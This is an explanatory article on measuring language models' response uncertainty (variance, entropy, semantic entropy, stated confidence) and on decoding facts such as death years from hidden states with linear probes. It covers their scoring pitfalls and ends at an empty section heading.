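# Response uncertainty in language models and how well their internal representations can be decoded

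## Background: sampled answers, hidden states and probes

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it may give different answers when asked the same question more than once. The spread of those answers is the model's response uncertainty. Researchers use it mostly as a warning sign, since answers that change from one attempt to the next are more often wrong. A separate line of research studies the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The standard tool is the probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact, such as the year a person died, directly from those numbers. The fact's decodability is how well the probe predicts it on examples outside the probe's training data.

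The two lines of work were largely separate until Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (2025) that they are closely linked. They hypothesized that probes do badly on the same inputs that draw inconsistent answers. Whether this holds depends a good deal on what one samples and what one probes for.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model that Wang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

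Layers add to the vector and do not replace it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). One addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, the update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is

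$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

Attention lets a single hidden state represent a whole name. The hidden state at the last token of "George Washington" carries information from the tokens before it, so it can differ from the hidden state for "Washington" in a sentence about the city.

After the final layer, the model takes the hidden state at the last position of the prompt and computes from it one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

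$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. With the same logits, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%.

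A pseudo-random draw then picks one token according to these probabilities. In the toy case at temperature 1, the leading token loses more than a third of the time. The program appends the winner to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, which means that an early draw shapes everything after it. An answer that happens to begin "He died in the spring of" has to go on from there, however unlikely that opening was. (Washington died in December.)

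Randomness enters only after the model has computed the prompt's hidden states, which are identical every time if the weights, prompt and arithmetic are the same. Wang and colleagues typically put each question to a model 20 times, and they give 1799 and 1796 as examples of years it might return for a question about Washington. Those two answers would be draws from one distribution, which the model computed from one set of hidden states. The main reason to expect a link between sampling and probing is that the hidden states a probe reads also determine how widely the answers can vary.

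Always choosing the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero, removes most of the variation, but rounding errors leave some behind. The sum of a long list of floating-point numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can change with the other requests a server is processing in the same batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this numerical noise across several models and processors and found that it hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 by default, where random sampling produces variation even without this noise.

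### Reading a year out of a hidden state

The probes that Wang and colleagues used come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which set out to extract a literal map and timeline from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. One of its six datasets lists 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, saved the hidden state at the name's last token, and trained a probe to predict the death year from it, leaving the language model unchanged. The input can be just a name, such as "Cleopatra". Asking for the fact explicitly in the prompt made little or no difference to the probe's scores.

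A linear probe is about as simple as a predictor gets. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state; it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, and the total is the predicted year. Ridge regression finds the weights by solving

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

Here $A$ is a table whose rows are the hidden states, one per person, and $Y$ is the column of true death years. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by $\lambda$, a number that controls how strongly large weights are penalized. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only some thousands of names to train on could fit the training data by picking up coincidences in it. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing candidate values on training examples left out of the fit,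 then score the probe on a separate test set.

Researchers use a linear probe because a more powerful one might learn to work out the answer by itself, and we would then learn little about the language model from the probe's success. For death years, the linear probe also did almost as well as a more powerful one. On the largest Llama-2 model, it scored 0.835, compared with 0.839 for a small neural network.

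Those scores are values of R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average year $\bar{y}$. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Across three sizes of Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes scored between 0.785 and 0.835 on death years and between 0.881 and 0.911 on the coordinates of places around the world. In 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard had probed language models for the coordinates of cities and found limited information. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to model size, since the largest model in that work was about 200 times smaller than the largest Llama-2.

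A probe can reach an R² near 0.8 and still make large errors. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the death-year probe and found an R² of 0.78 for the smallest Llama-2 model, yet half the predictions were off by more than 95 years. The death years span nearly 2,800 years, so an error of a century is small relative to the spread. If everyone in the set had died in the same century, errors of the same size would push R² well below zero. When one group of inputs has a lower R² than another, the probe may therefore be less accurate on that group, or the group's targets may just be closer together. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues more broadly that a raw R² has no fixed meaning, because part of any score may reflect information already available in the input text.

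Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a good probe score shows that the information is available in the hidden states but does not imply that the model uses it when it answers.

### Facts, correctness and uncertainty as targets

Besides death years, a probe can be trained to predict quite different things from the same hidden state. The literature on "uncertainty" in language models mixes at least three of these targets.

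Suppose a model answers the Washington question 20 times, giving 1799 in 15 answers and 1796 in the other five. An attribute probe's target is a fact about the world, so it should output 1799. That label comes from a reference book and would be the same for any model. A correctness probe should classify a given answer as right if it is 1799 and wrong if it is 1796, so its label depends on both the model and the reference book. An uncertainty probe's target is the spread of the model's answers, here a variance of about 1.7, which can be computed without knowing when Washington died.

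Correctness is a yes-or-no matter, so probes that predict it are scored by AUROC instead of R². The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, even if the model is right nine times in ten. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) uses AUROC for probes that predict whether a model's response is correct, as labelled by a second language model.

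The position of the hidden state also affects what a probe can estimate. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes one probe that reads the hidden state after the last token and another that reads it right after the question. The second probe has no answer to judge yet, so it estimates the model's chance of getting the question right. Both probes are single linear layers trained with binary cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

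The term "uncertainty" can be misleading here. The linear directions that *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) describes as representations of uncertainty predict correctness. Uncertainty and correctness are related, but only loosely. In the experiments on AI agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), tasks on which repeated runs followed at most two different sequences of actions were correct 82 to 87% of the time, compared with 41 to 65% for tasks with four or more. More than one in eight of the consistent tasks were still wrong.

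Whether uncertain inputs are harder to probe is therefore a separate question for each target. They plausibly are for attribute probes. If the hidden state for an obscure name contains little information about when the person lived, both the probe and the rest of the model have little to use, and the sampled years will vary. But a bad answer doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested models on picking the right item out of the prompt. When they picked a wrong one, a linear probe recovered the right one from the same hidden state with a median accuracy of 29% and a best of 65%, against a baseline of 12.5%. These answers were wrong rather than inconsistent, and the facts were in the prompt rather than the model's memory, so the result doesn't settle the question for death years. It does show that a model's output can't be treated as a readout of everything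 its hidden state contains.

Correctness probes could easily show the opposite pattern, working better where a model's answers vary. When the answers agree, most of them are right, which leaves the probe few errors to learn from, whereas varied answers include plenty of both right and wrong ones.

There is no particular reason to expect an uncertainty probe to do worse on highly uncertain inputs. Those inputs have large target values, and large values need not be harder to predict than small ones. Given the name of a minor medieval bishop, an attribute probe might predict the year he died very poorly, while an uncertainty probe could easily predict that the model's answers will vary widely. Kossen and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

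### Where the hypothesis came from

Wang and colleagues focus on attribute probes. They had tried to predict the prices of products in a dataset of Amazon Fashion listings from a language model's hidden states, but the probe found no meaningful pattern. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the prices directly, its answers were highly inconsistent. But GPT-4 reliably gave correct answers on tasks that other researchers had already probed successfully. From this contrast they inferred that response uncertainty and probe performance are correlated, reasoning that a model's answers and a probe's predictions both originate in the model's internal representations. They also saw that this could spare researchers some of the laborious work of labeling data for a probe. If the correlation holds, a researcher could first ask the model the question a few dozen times and skip the labeling when the answers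 vary widely.

The price example is weak evidence. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's hidden states, so the probe and the inconsistent answers presumably came from two different models. Both failures can also be explained by missing information. The description of a cotton shirt does not determine whether it costs $12 or $60, and no predictor can recover a number that its input does not determine. A fair test needs questions with one right answer that the model could have learned from its training text. Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets of people, works, headlines and places come much closer to that, and Wang and colleagues later reported a strong negative correlation between response uncertainty and probe performance on them.

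## Measuring uncertainty across sampled responses

To measure how uncertain a model is about the year George Washington died, a researcher fixes the wording of the question, samples multiple replies, extracts an answer from each and computes a score from the answers. Every step affects the result. The choice of score matters a great deal because two reasonable scores can rank the same two questions differently by uncertainty.

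### From a prompt to a set of answers

Answers can vary for reasons that have little to do with the fact in question. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, list four: the prompt leaves out something the answer depends on, the model isn't good enough, the task has no fixed answer (predicting a coin toss, for example), or the model phrases one answer in several ways. They kept the model and its sampling settings fixed and varied how much information the prompt contained. To compare a model's uncertainty about different historical figures, a researcher must also keep the prompt the same except for the name.

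Wang and colleagues used the template "Return the death year of", followed by the name. Such a terse prompt leaves the model little room to vary its phrasing, which makes the answers easier to compare, but the result may depend on that particular wording. Wang and colleagues tried three other wordings on one model, including an instruction to play a historian, and found the correlation they were looking for with all of them, though its strength varied. Some methods reword the prompt from one sample to the next, as Ou, Liang and colleagues describe in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026). The resulting score reflects both the model's uncertainty about the fact and its sensitivity to wording.

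The usual temperature is 1 because the softmax then uses the model's logits unchanged, so the share of samples that give an answer estimates the probability that the model assigns to it. Any other temperature changes the spread of the samples without changing the model, as in Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, so scores from different temperatures are not comparable. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 and found that their main result was fairly stable up to 1.

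Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also sampled at temperature 1, but they excluded the least likely tokens at each step. They kept the 50 most probable tokens, then narrowed these to the top ones that together held 90% of the probability. This prevents some bizarre answers but hides a little real uncertainty. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best attempt and graded it for accuracy.

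Taking more samples makes the measurement more precise but requires more compute. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question, and Wang and colleagues used 20. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, a 36% chance with 20, and a 13% chance with 40. But the six datasets that Wang and colleagues used have about 187,000 entries in total, so going from 20 samples to 40 would require another 3.7 million responses per model.

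The next step, extracting the answer from each reply, is easy to get wrong. For a death year, it means turning "He died on December 14, 1799" into 1799. Cleopatra, one of the names in the data, died in 30 BC. If half the replies give "30 BC" and half give "-30", a parser that ignores "BC" will record a mixture of 30 and −30, with a variance of 900, even though the replies agree completely.

Some replies contain no year, because the model refuses or names only a century. Dropping these replies can make a model look certain when it mostly declined to answer. Suppose 12 of 20 replies are refusals and the other eight say 1450. Without the refusals, the answers all agree. If all the refusals count as one answer, the entropy (a measure of spread explained below) is 0.67, nearly that of an even split between two years. Variance can't include refusals, since they aren't numbers.

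Wang and colleagues don't say how they handled such replies. The handling could matter most for obscure names, which a study of uncertainty most needs to get right. It is probably safest to report the refusal rate separately and require a minimum number of usable answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 uncertainty measures on five models. Its grader labels refusals separately from wrong answers, although no model refused to answer a clear question.

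### Scoring the spread

Let $a_1, \dots, a_M$ be the extracted answers. If they are numbers, the obvious score is the variance, the average squared distance from their mean $\bar{a}$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(a_i - \bar{a})^2$$

Variance reflects how far apart the answers are, which is usually desirable for years, since 1798 is much closer than 1650 to being right for Washington's death. Variance also matches R², which scores a probe by squared error. Wang and colleagues used it as their default.

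Entropy depends only on how often each distinct answer occurs. With $p_k$ for the share of samples that give the $k$-th distinct answer, it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy, measured here in nats, is 0 if all the answers agree, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, and $\ln M$ if all $M$ answers differ. An even simpler score is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, or $\max_k p_k$. Agreement is easy to explain but ignores how the other answers are distributed. If half the answers are 1799, agreement is 50% whether the other half are all 1796 or are spread across ten different years.

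Entropy and agreement both need a rule for when two answers are the same. For years the rule is trivial. For sentences it is not: "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and an entropy over raw strings counts them as disagreement, which inflates the score, as *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning first. Farquhar and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-3.5, judge whether one answer implies another in the context of the question, and then the reverse. If both implications hold, the two answers go in the same group. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the replies $s$ in it, given the prompt $x$, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

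$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

In practice, sampling produces only a few groups, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the groups' probabilities to add up to 1. When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead, and they found that it works about as well. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Kossen and colleagues' probes require less computation than sampling because they need only a single pass through the model.

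The grouping can wrongly separate replies that are consistent with each other. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1998 and others gave October 1, 1998. The year alone doesn't imply the exact date, so the method put them in separate groups and a correct answer looked unreliable. Extracting the year from each reply before grouping removes this problem. For death years, discrete semantic entropy is then the entropy over distinct years.

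### Twenty answers, two rankings

Suppose a model answers a death-year question 20 times, and consider two possible sets of answers.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1799 (18 times), 1796, 1979 | every year from 1790 to 1809, once each |
| Variance | about 1,542 | 33.25 |
| Entropy | 0.39 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Share of the commonest answer | 90% | 5% |

By variance, set A is the more uncertain by a factor of 46. By entropy and agreement, it is much the more certain.

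One answer in set A, 1979 (1799 with two digits swapped), is 171 years from the mean and contributes 95% of the variance. The variance of the other 19 answers is 0.45. Set B has the highest entropy possible for 20 samples, and its entropy would be the same if its answers were a century apart.

The right ranking depends on how the answers will be used. Set A is better for someone who needs the exact year, and set B is better for someone who can't tolerate a large error. If the true year is 1799, a random answer from set A is exactly right 90% of the time, compared with 5% for set B. But set B's answers are never off by more than ten years, and their average squared error is 33.5, compared with about 1,620 for set A.

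This affects any study that sorts inputs by uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues did before they trained their probes. A name with answers like set A's would count as uncertain under variance but certain under entropy, so it is sensible to compute both. One could also use a measure of distance that ignores extremes, such as the range of the middle half of the answers. In set A the middle ten answers are all 1799, and in set B they range from 1795 to 1804.

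Wang and colleagues computed entropy only for the three datasets whose targets are years. They say it doesn't suit coordinates because small numerical differences can be large distances on the map. This is true (one degree of latitude is about 111 kilometers), but the bigger problem is that replies pointing to practically the same spot count as completely different answers, because a model can write coordinates to four or more decimals. Twenty latitudes from 40.7120 to 40.7139 have an entropy of 3.00 nats, the same as set B, even though they all lie within about 210 meters.

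Rounding doesn't really solve this. Rounding to the nearest degree treats 40.49 and 40.51 as different answers, though they are about two kilometers apart, and 40.51 and 41.49, which are 109 kilometers apart, as the same answer. Variance avoids this problem except near the 180th meridian, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Sampling is expensive, and there are cheaper options. One is to take a single reply $y$ and multiply the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The negative logarithm of the product serves as an uncertainty score:

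$$U(y \mid x) = -\ln p(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the reply is just a year, such as 1799, reading its probability directly from the model is arguably better than sampling, because the share of samples with that year at temperature 1 only estimates that probability.

This score makes long replies look uncertain merely because they are long. A reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of 35%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes this bias. Dividing the score by the number of tokens helps, although Farquhar and colleagues concede that there is little theoretical justification for it in the literature.

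Differences in wording also complicate the use of token probabilities. In an example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless change to the prompt, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for an urgent response is still 0.60. Not every company exposes token probabilities, so *Why Don't You Know?* includes a limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 that uses only their text.

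Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. The researcher can show the model its own answer and ask for the probability that it is correct. Alternatively, as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) explains, the researcher can ask whether the answer is true or false and use the probability the model assigns to the token "True". The researcher can also combine this approach with sampling by weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence.

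Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence is generally miscalibrated, so a model that claims 90% confidence isn't right nine times in ten. In their example, a model claims to be 100% confident in a wrong answer about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. Dixon found that, on summaries of financial data, probabilities derived from the model's phrases did better than the numbers it stated.

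A more basic objection is that a model's stated confidence estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, not how much its answers vary across samples. A model could answer 1799 in every sample and report 60% confidence each time.

### How the measures rank

Evaluations of these measures test how well they predict wrong answers, which is related to measuring spread but not the same. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer is true. They tested models that are now old, such as Llama 2, and two evaluations from 2026 found more mixed results.

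Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods, 16 of them on direct answers without written reasoning. They averaged the ranks over seven metrics on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. Two agreement-based scores, Deg and EigV, came first, followed by the probability of the token sequence and then by methods that rely on the model's own judgment. Deg is one minus the average similarity between pairs of samples, and EigV is roughly a count of the separate groups of answers. In the worked example, if identical years have a similarity of 1 and different years 0, Deg is 0.19 for set A and 0.95 for set B, and EigV is 3 and 20. Both scores, like entropy, therefore rate set B as more uncertain.

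The margins are often tiny, though. Deg and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia questions with the smallest Qwen3 model. Both were at about 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on grade-school math problems, which the model had to answer without written reasoning.

*Why Don't You Know?* uses larger models and a different metric, the prediction rejection ratio. It measures how much the remaining answers improve when one discards the most uncertain answers first. A score of 1 is as good as discarding the wrong answers first, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The averages over five models were:

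| Measure | One correct answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Token-sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 |

Semantic density, which scored highest on questions with one correct answer, measures how much probability lies close in meaning to the model's most likely reply. The average score for stated confidence obscures a large difference between models. It scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1, far ahead of every other measure, but 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of all 16. Stated confidence can therefore be useful for ranking a model's answers even if it is poorly calibrated, but only for some models.

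Semantic entropy, EigV and Deg differ by about 0.03 on questions with one correct answer, and all three score about 0.16 lower when a question has several valid answers. The choice of measure seems to matter less than the type of question. Neither of the 2026 evaluations tested variance, so the case for it rests on the argument about distance rather than on benchmark results.

### What the scores miss

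Wang and colleagues requested release years for entries including "Stephen King's It", which could mean the 1986 novel or a 2017 film adaptation. If ten replies give 1986 and ten give 2017, the entropy is 0.69 and the variance is 240. A model could produce these answers whether it encodes both dates correctly or does not encode which year belongs to which work.

Researchers usually call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from randomness or ambiguity and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a question about tomorrow's temperature, which nobody can answer with certainty. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a question about the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which is 5, though GPT-4o mini answered 6. Papers apply the two labels differently, so "ambiguity" and "missing knowledge" are clearer terms. Zhang and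 colleagues classify an underspecified prompt as a source of epistemic uncertainty, because more information in the prompt reduces it. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with medical questions, classifies vague questions as a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) offers a way to tell them apart. The method generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the answers. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of answers to the $j$-th of $N$ clarified versions and $\bar{p}$ the average of these distributions. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

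$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j H(p_j)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j H(p_j)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

For *It*, the question could be clarified to specify either the novel or the film. A model that has learned both dates gives one consistent answer to each version, so the missing-knowledge term is 0 and the whole 0.69 is ambiguity. If the model's answers still split evenly between 1986 and 2017 on both versions, the whole 0.69 is missing knowledge. This method requires several times as many samples, but separating ambiguity from missing knowledge can be useful in practice. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a signal of ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores.

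However, ambiguity does not always scatter the answers. *Why Don't You Know?* uses 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single correct answer, and another has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". Uncertainty scores rose on the version with several correct answers, even when the model answered correctly. This is expected because a model that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ valid answers has an entropy of $\ln N$ even with no gap in its knowledge.

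The remaining version leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time and otherwise tended to answer the same reading of the question each time. Their uncertainty scores on these questions were lower than on questions they got wrong, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the question was clear. For example, a model that always takes *It* to be the novel would answer 1986 every time and get a low uncertainty score.

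A model can also be consistently wrong. If all 20 replies say that Washington died in 1796, the variance and entropy are 0 and agreement is 100%, just as they would be if every reply gave the correct year, 1799. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a similar case, where five samples share the same wrong meaning and semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is meant to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, such as when a model sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a closely related wrong one. It does not detect an error that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time, however many samples are drawn.

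## Measuring how well a representation can be decoded

A decodability score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the language model. Two researchers could probe the same model for the same death years and report very different numbers because they read different layers, divided the names differently or used different scores. This is especially a problem when comparing confident inputs with uncertain ones, because a choice that favors one group can look like a difference in what the model represents.

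### What to predict and where to read it

The target needs a sensible scale and reliable labels. Under squared error, missing one ancient king's death by 200 years adds as much to the loss as missing a hundred modern deaths by 20 years each, so a few ancient names can dominate the fit. Taking the logarithm of the target sometimes helps, and Garg did this for a target with a long tail of large values. Results for correctness probes depend on how the answers are graded. *From Signals to Transfer* compared three automatic grading methods and found that probes trained on a language model's grades had a higher AUROC than probes trained on grades based on word overlap with the reference answer.

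Probing the last token of a name works well only after several layers have processed it. On the smallest Llama-2 model, Barenholtz's probe for death years had an R² of 0.31 before any layer had processed the token, compared with 0.78 at a later layer. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores fell more than they expected when they put ten random tokens in front of each name. Their headline probes improved when they added a period to the headline and read the hidden state there, perhaps because the model uses the period to summarize the sentence. For probes that judge a whole response, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) got the best results by averaging the hidden states of several tokens.

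Results depend less on the choice of layer, as long as it is not one of the first. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose through the first half of each model and then leveled off, and they made many of their comparisons 60% of the way through. Barenholtz chose layer 24 of 32 for death years by testing each candidate on names set aside from the training data. If a researcher instead tries all 32 layers and reports the best test score, that score is partly due to luck, especially when the group of names is small.

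### The probe, the penalty and the split

A more powerful probe does not always score higher. On the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark's neural network did worse than their linear probe at dating news headlines (an R² of 0.467 against 0.564). *From Signals to Transfer* found that nonlinear probes improved weak inputs, such as a single summary number, but added little when the input was a full hidden state. The nonlinear probes also generally did worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

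The penalty on large weights can change a probe substantially with little effect on its score. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whether the penalty was strong, weak or absent, but the features it relied on depended on the penalty. The score is therefore enough to tell whether the information is available, but not which part of the hidden state carries it.

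Another way to restrain a probe is to give it fewer numbers. Barenholtz compressed the 4,096 numbers of each hidden state to 300, and the R² for death years fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The amount of training data also affects how well a probe performs, so results from groups of different sizes are hard to compare. *From Signals to Transfer* found that correctness probes became useful with 128 to 256 labeled examples and improved only modestly after that, but the same number may not be enough for predicting years.

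The last choice in training is how to divide the data. A random split tests the probe on new names from familiar countries and centuries. A probe could do well on this test by giving every place the average position of the country the model associates it with, which would make it look as though the model had a map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also left out one country or century at a time. They measured proximity error, which for each entity is the share of all entities whose predicted locations are closer to that entity's true location than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century barely changed it, from 0.115 to 0.119.

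Probes do much worse when the gaps in their training data are larger. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and the probes predicted the missing coordinates worse than a constant guess. When the death years were divided into five blocks with equal numbers of people, the smallest Llama-2 model's R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. A probe can presumably fill in one missing century from the centuries on either side but has much more trouble extending a timeline. A random split is still suitable for testing whether a hidden state contains a date that a probe can extract with help from similar names, but a good score on it doesn't show that the model has a timeline of its own.

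### Control tasks

Even a good score on new data could reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

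A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was also able to learn the control's arbitrary labels almost as well. Cutting it to ten hidden units reduced its control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not reliably widen the gap between real and control accuracy.

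Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe scores. But they have well-known problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task without learning any parameters, by returning the label a word had in training and guessing the most common label for new words. A high control score therefore doesn't prove that a probe is complicated. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy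 dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation too.

The control has a more practical problem with death years. It relies on the same words appearing in both the training and test sets, but each historical figure appears only once. If a researcher gave every person a random death year, even a powerful probe couldn't predict the years of people it had never seen, so every probe would pass the control. The main risk with names is that a probe picks up clues that many names share, such as spellings typical of a country or period, and detecting that takes a different baseline.

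### How R² depends on the spread of the labels

With $e$ for the root-mean-square error (a kind of typical error) and $s$ for the standard deviation of the labels, the formula for R² becomes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose a probe predicts people's year of death with the same typical error, 20 years, in three groups. Its R² is 0.96 in a group whose death years have a standard deviation of 100 years, 0.36 in a group with a standard deviation of 25 years, and zero in a group with a standard deviation of 20 years.

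This effect is large in the death-year data. Barenholtz found that 99.6% of the variance lies between centuries, so predicting from each person's century alone would give an R² very close to 1. Within centuries, the correlation between the true years and the smallest Llama-2 model's predictions is 0.12. This corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.01, compared with 0.78 across the whole dataset.

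An alternative to R² is the error in years or kilometers, which doesn't depend on the spread of the labels in the way R² does. The median error is also hardly affected by a few very large misses. But an error in years has no built-in baseline. If the labels have a standard deviation of 25 years, always guessing the average gives a typical error of 25 years, so an error of 20 is only a small improvement. A probe trained on people who all died within a few years of each other would have a tiny error even if it used no information from the hidden states. R² therefore tends to make probes look better on groups with widely spread labels, while raw error tends to favor groups with a narrow spread.

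Rank correlation measures only whether predictions are in the right order, so it doesn't change if they are all 50 years too late. This is useful when the order of events matters but their exact dates don't. Rank correlation is less sensitive than R² to the spread of the true dates, but it is still affected. Random errors of 20 years give an ordinary correlation of about 0.98 when the true dates have a standard deviation of 100 years and 0.78 when it is 25 years, and rank correlation behaves similarly. Proximity error accounts for how close together places are, since an error of 500 km matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia, but the score also depends on which other places are in the test set.

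One could instead choose subsets of the two groups with the same distribution of death years and compare their R² directly. This discards data, and it fails if most of the uncertain names are ancient and most of the confident ones are modern. At a minimum, a study should report the standard deviation of the labels, $s$, alongside R² so that readers can calculate the typical error as $s\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

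### Scoring a single input

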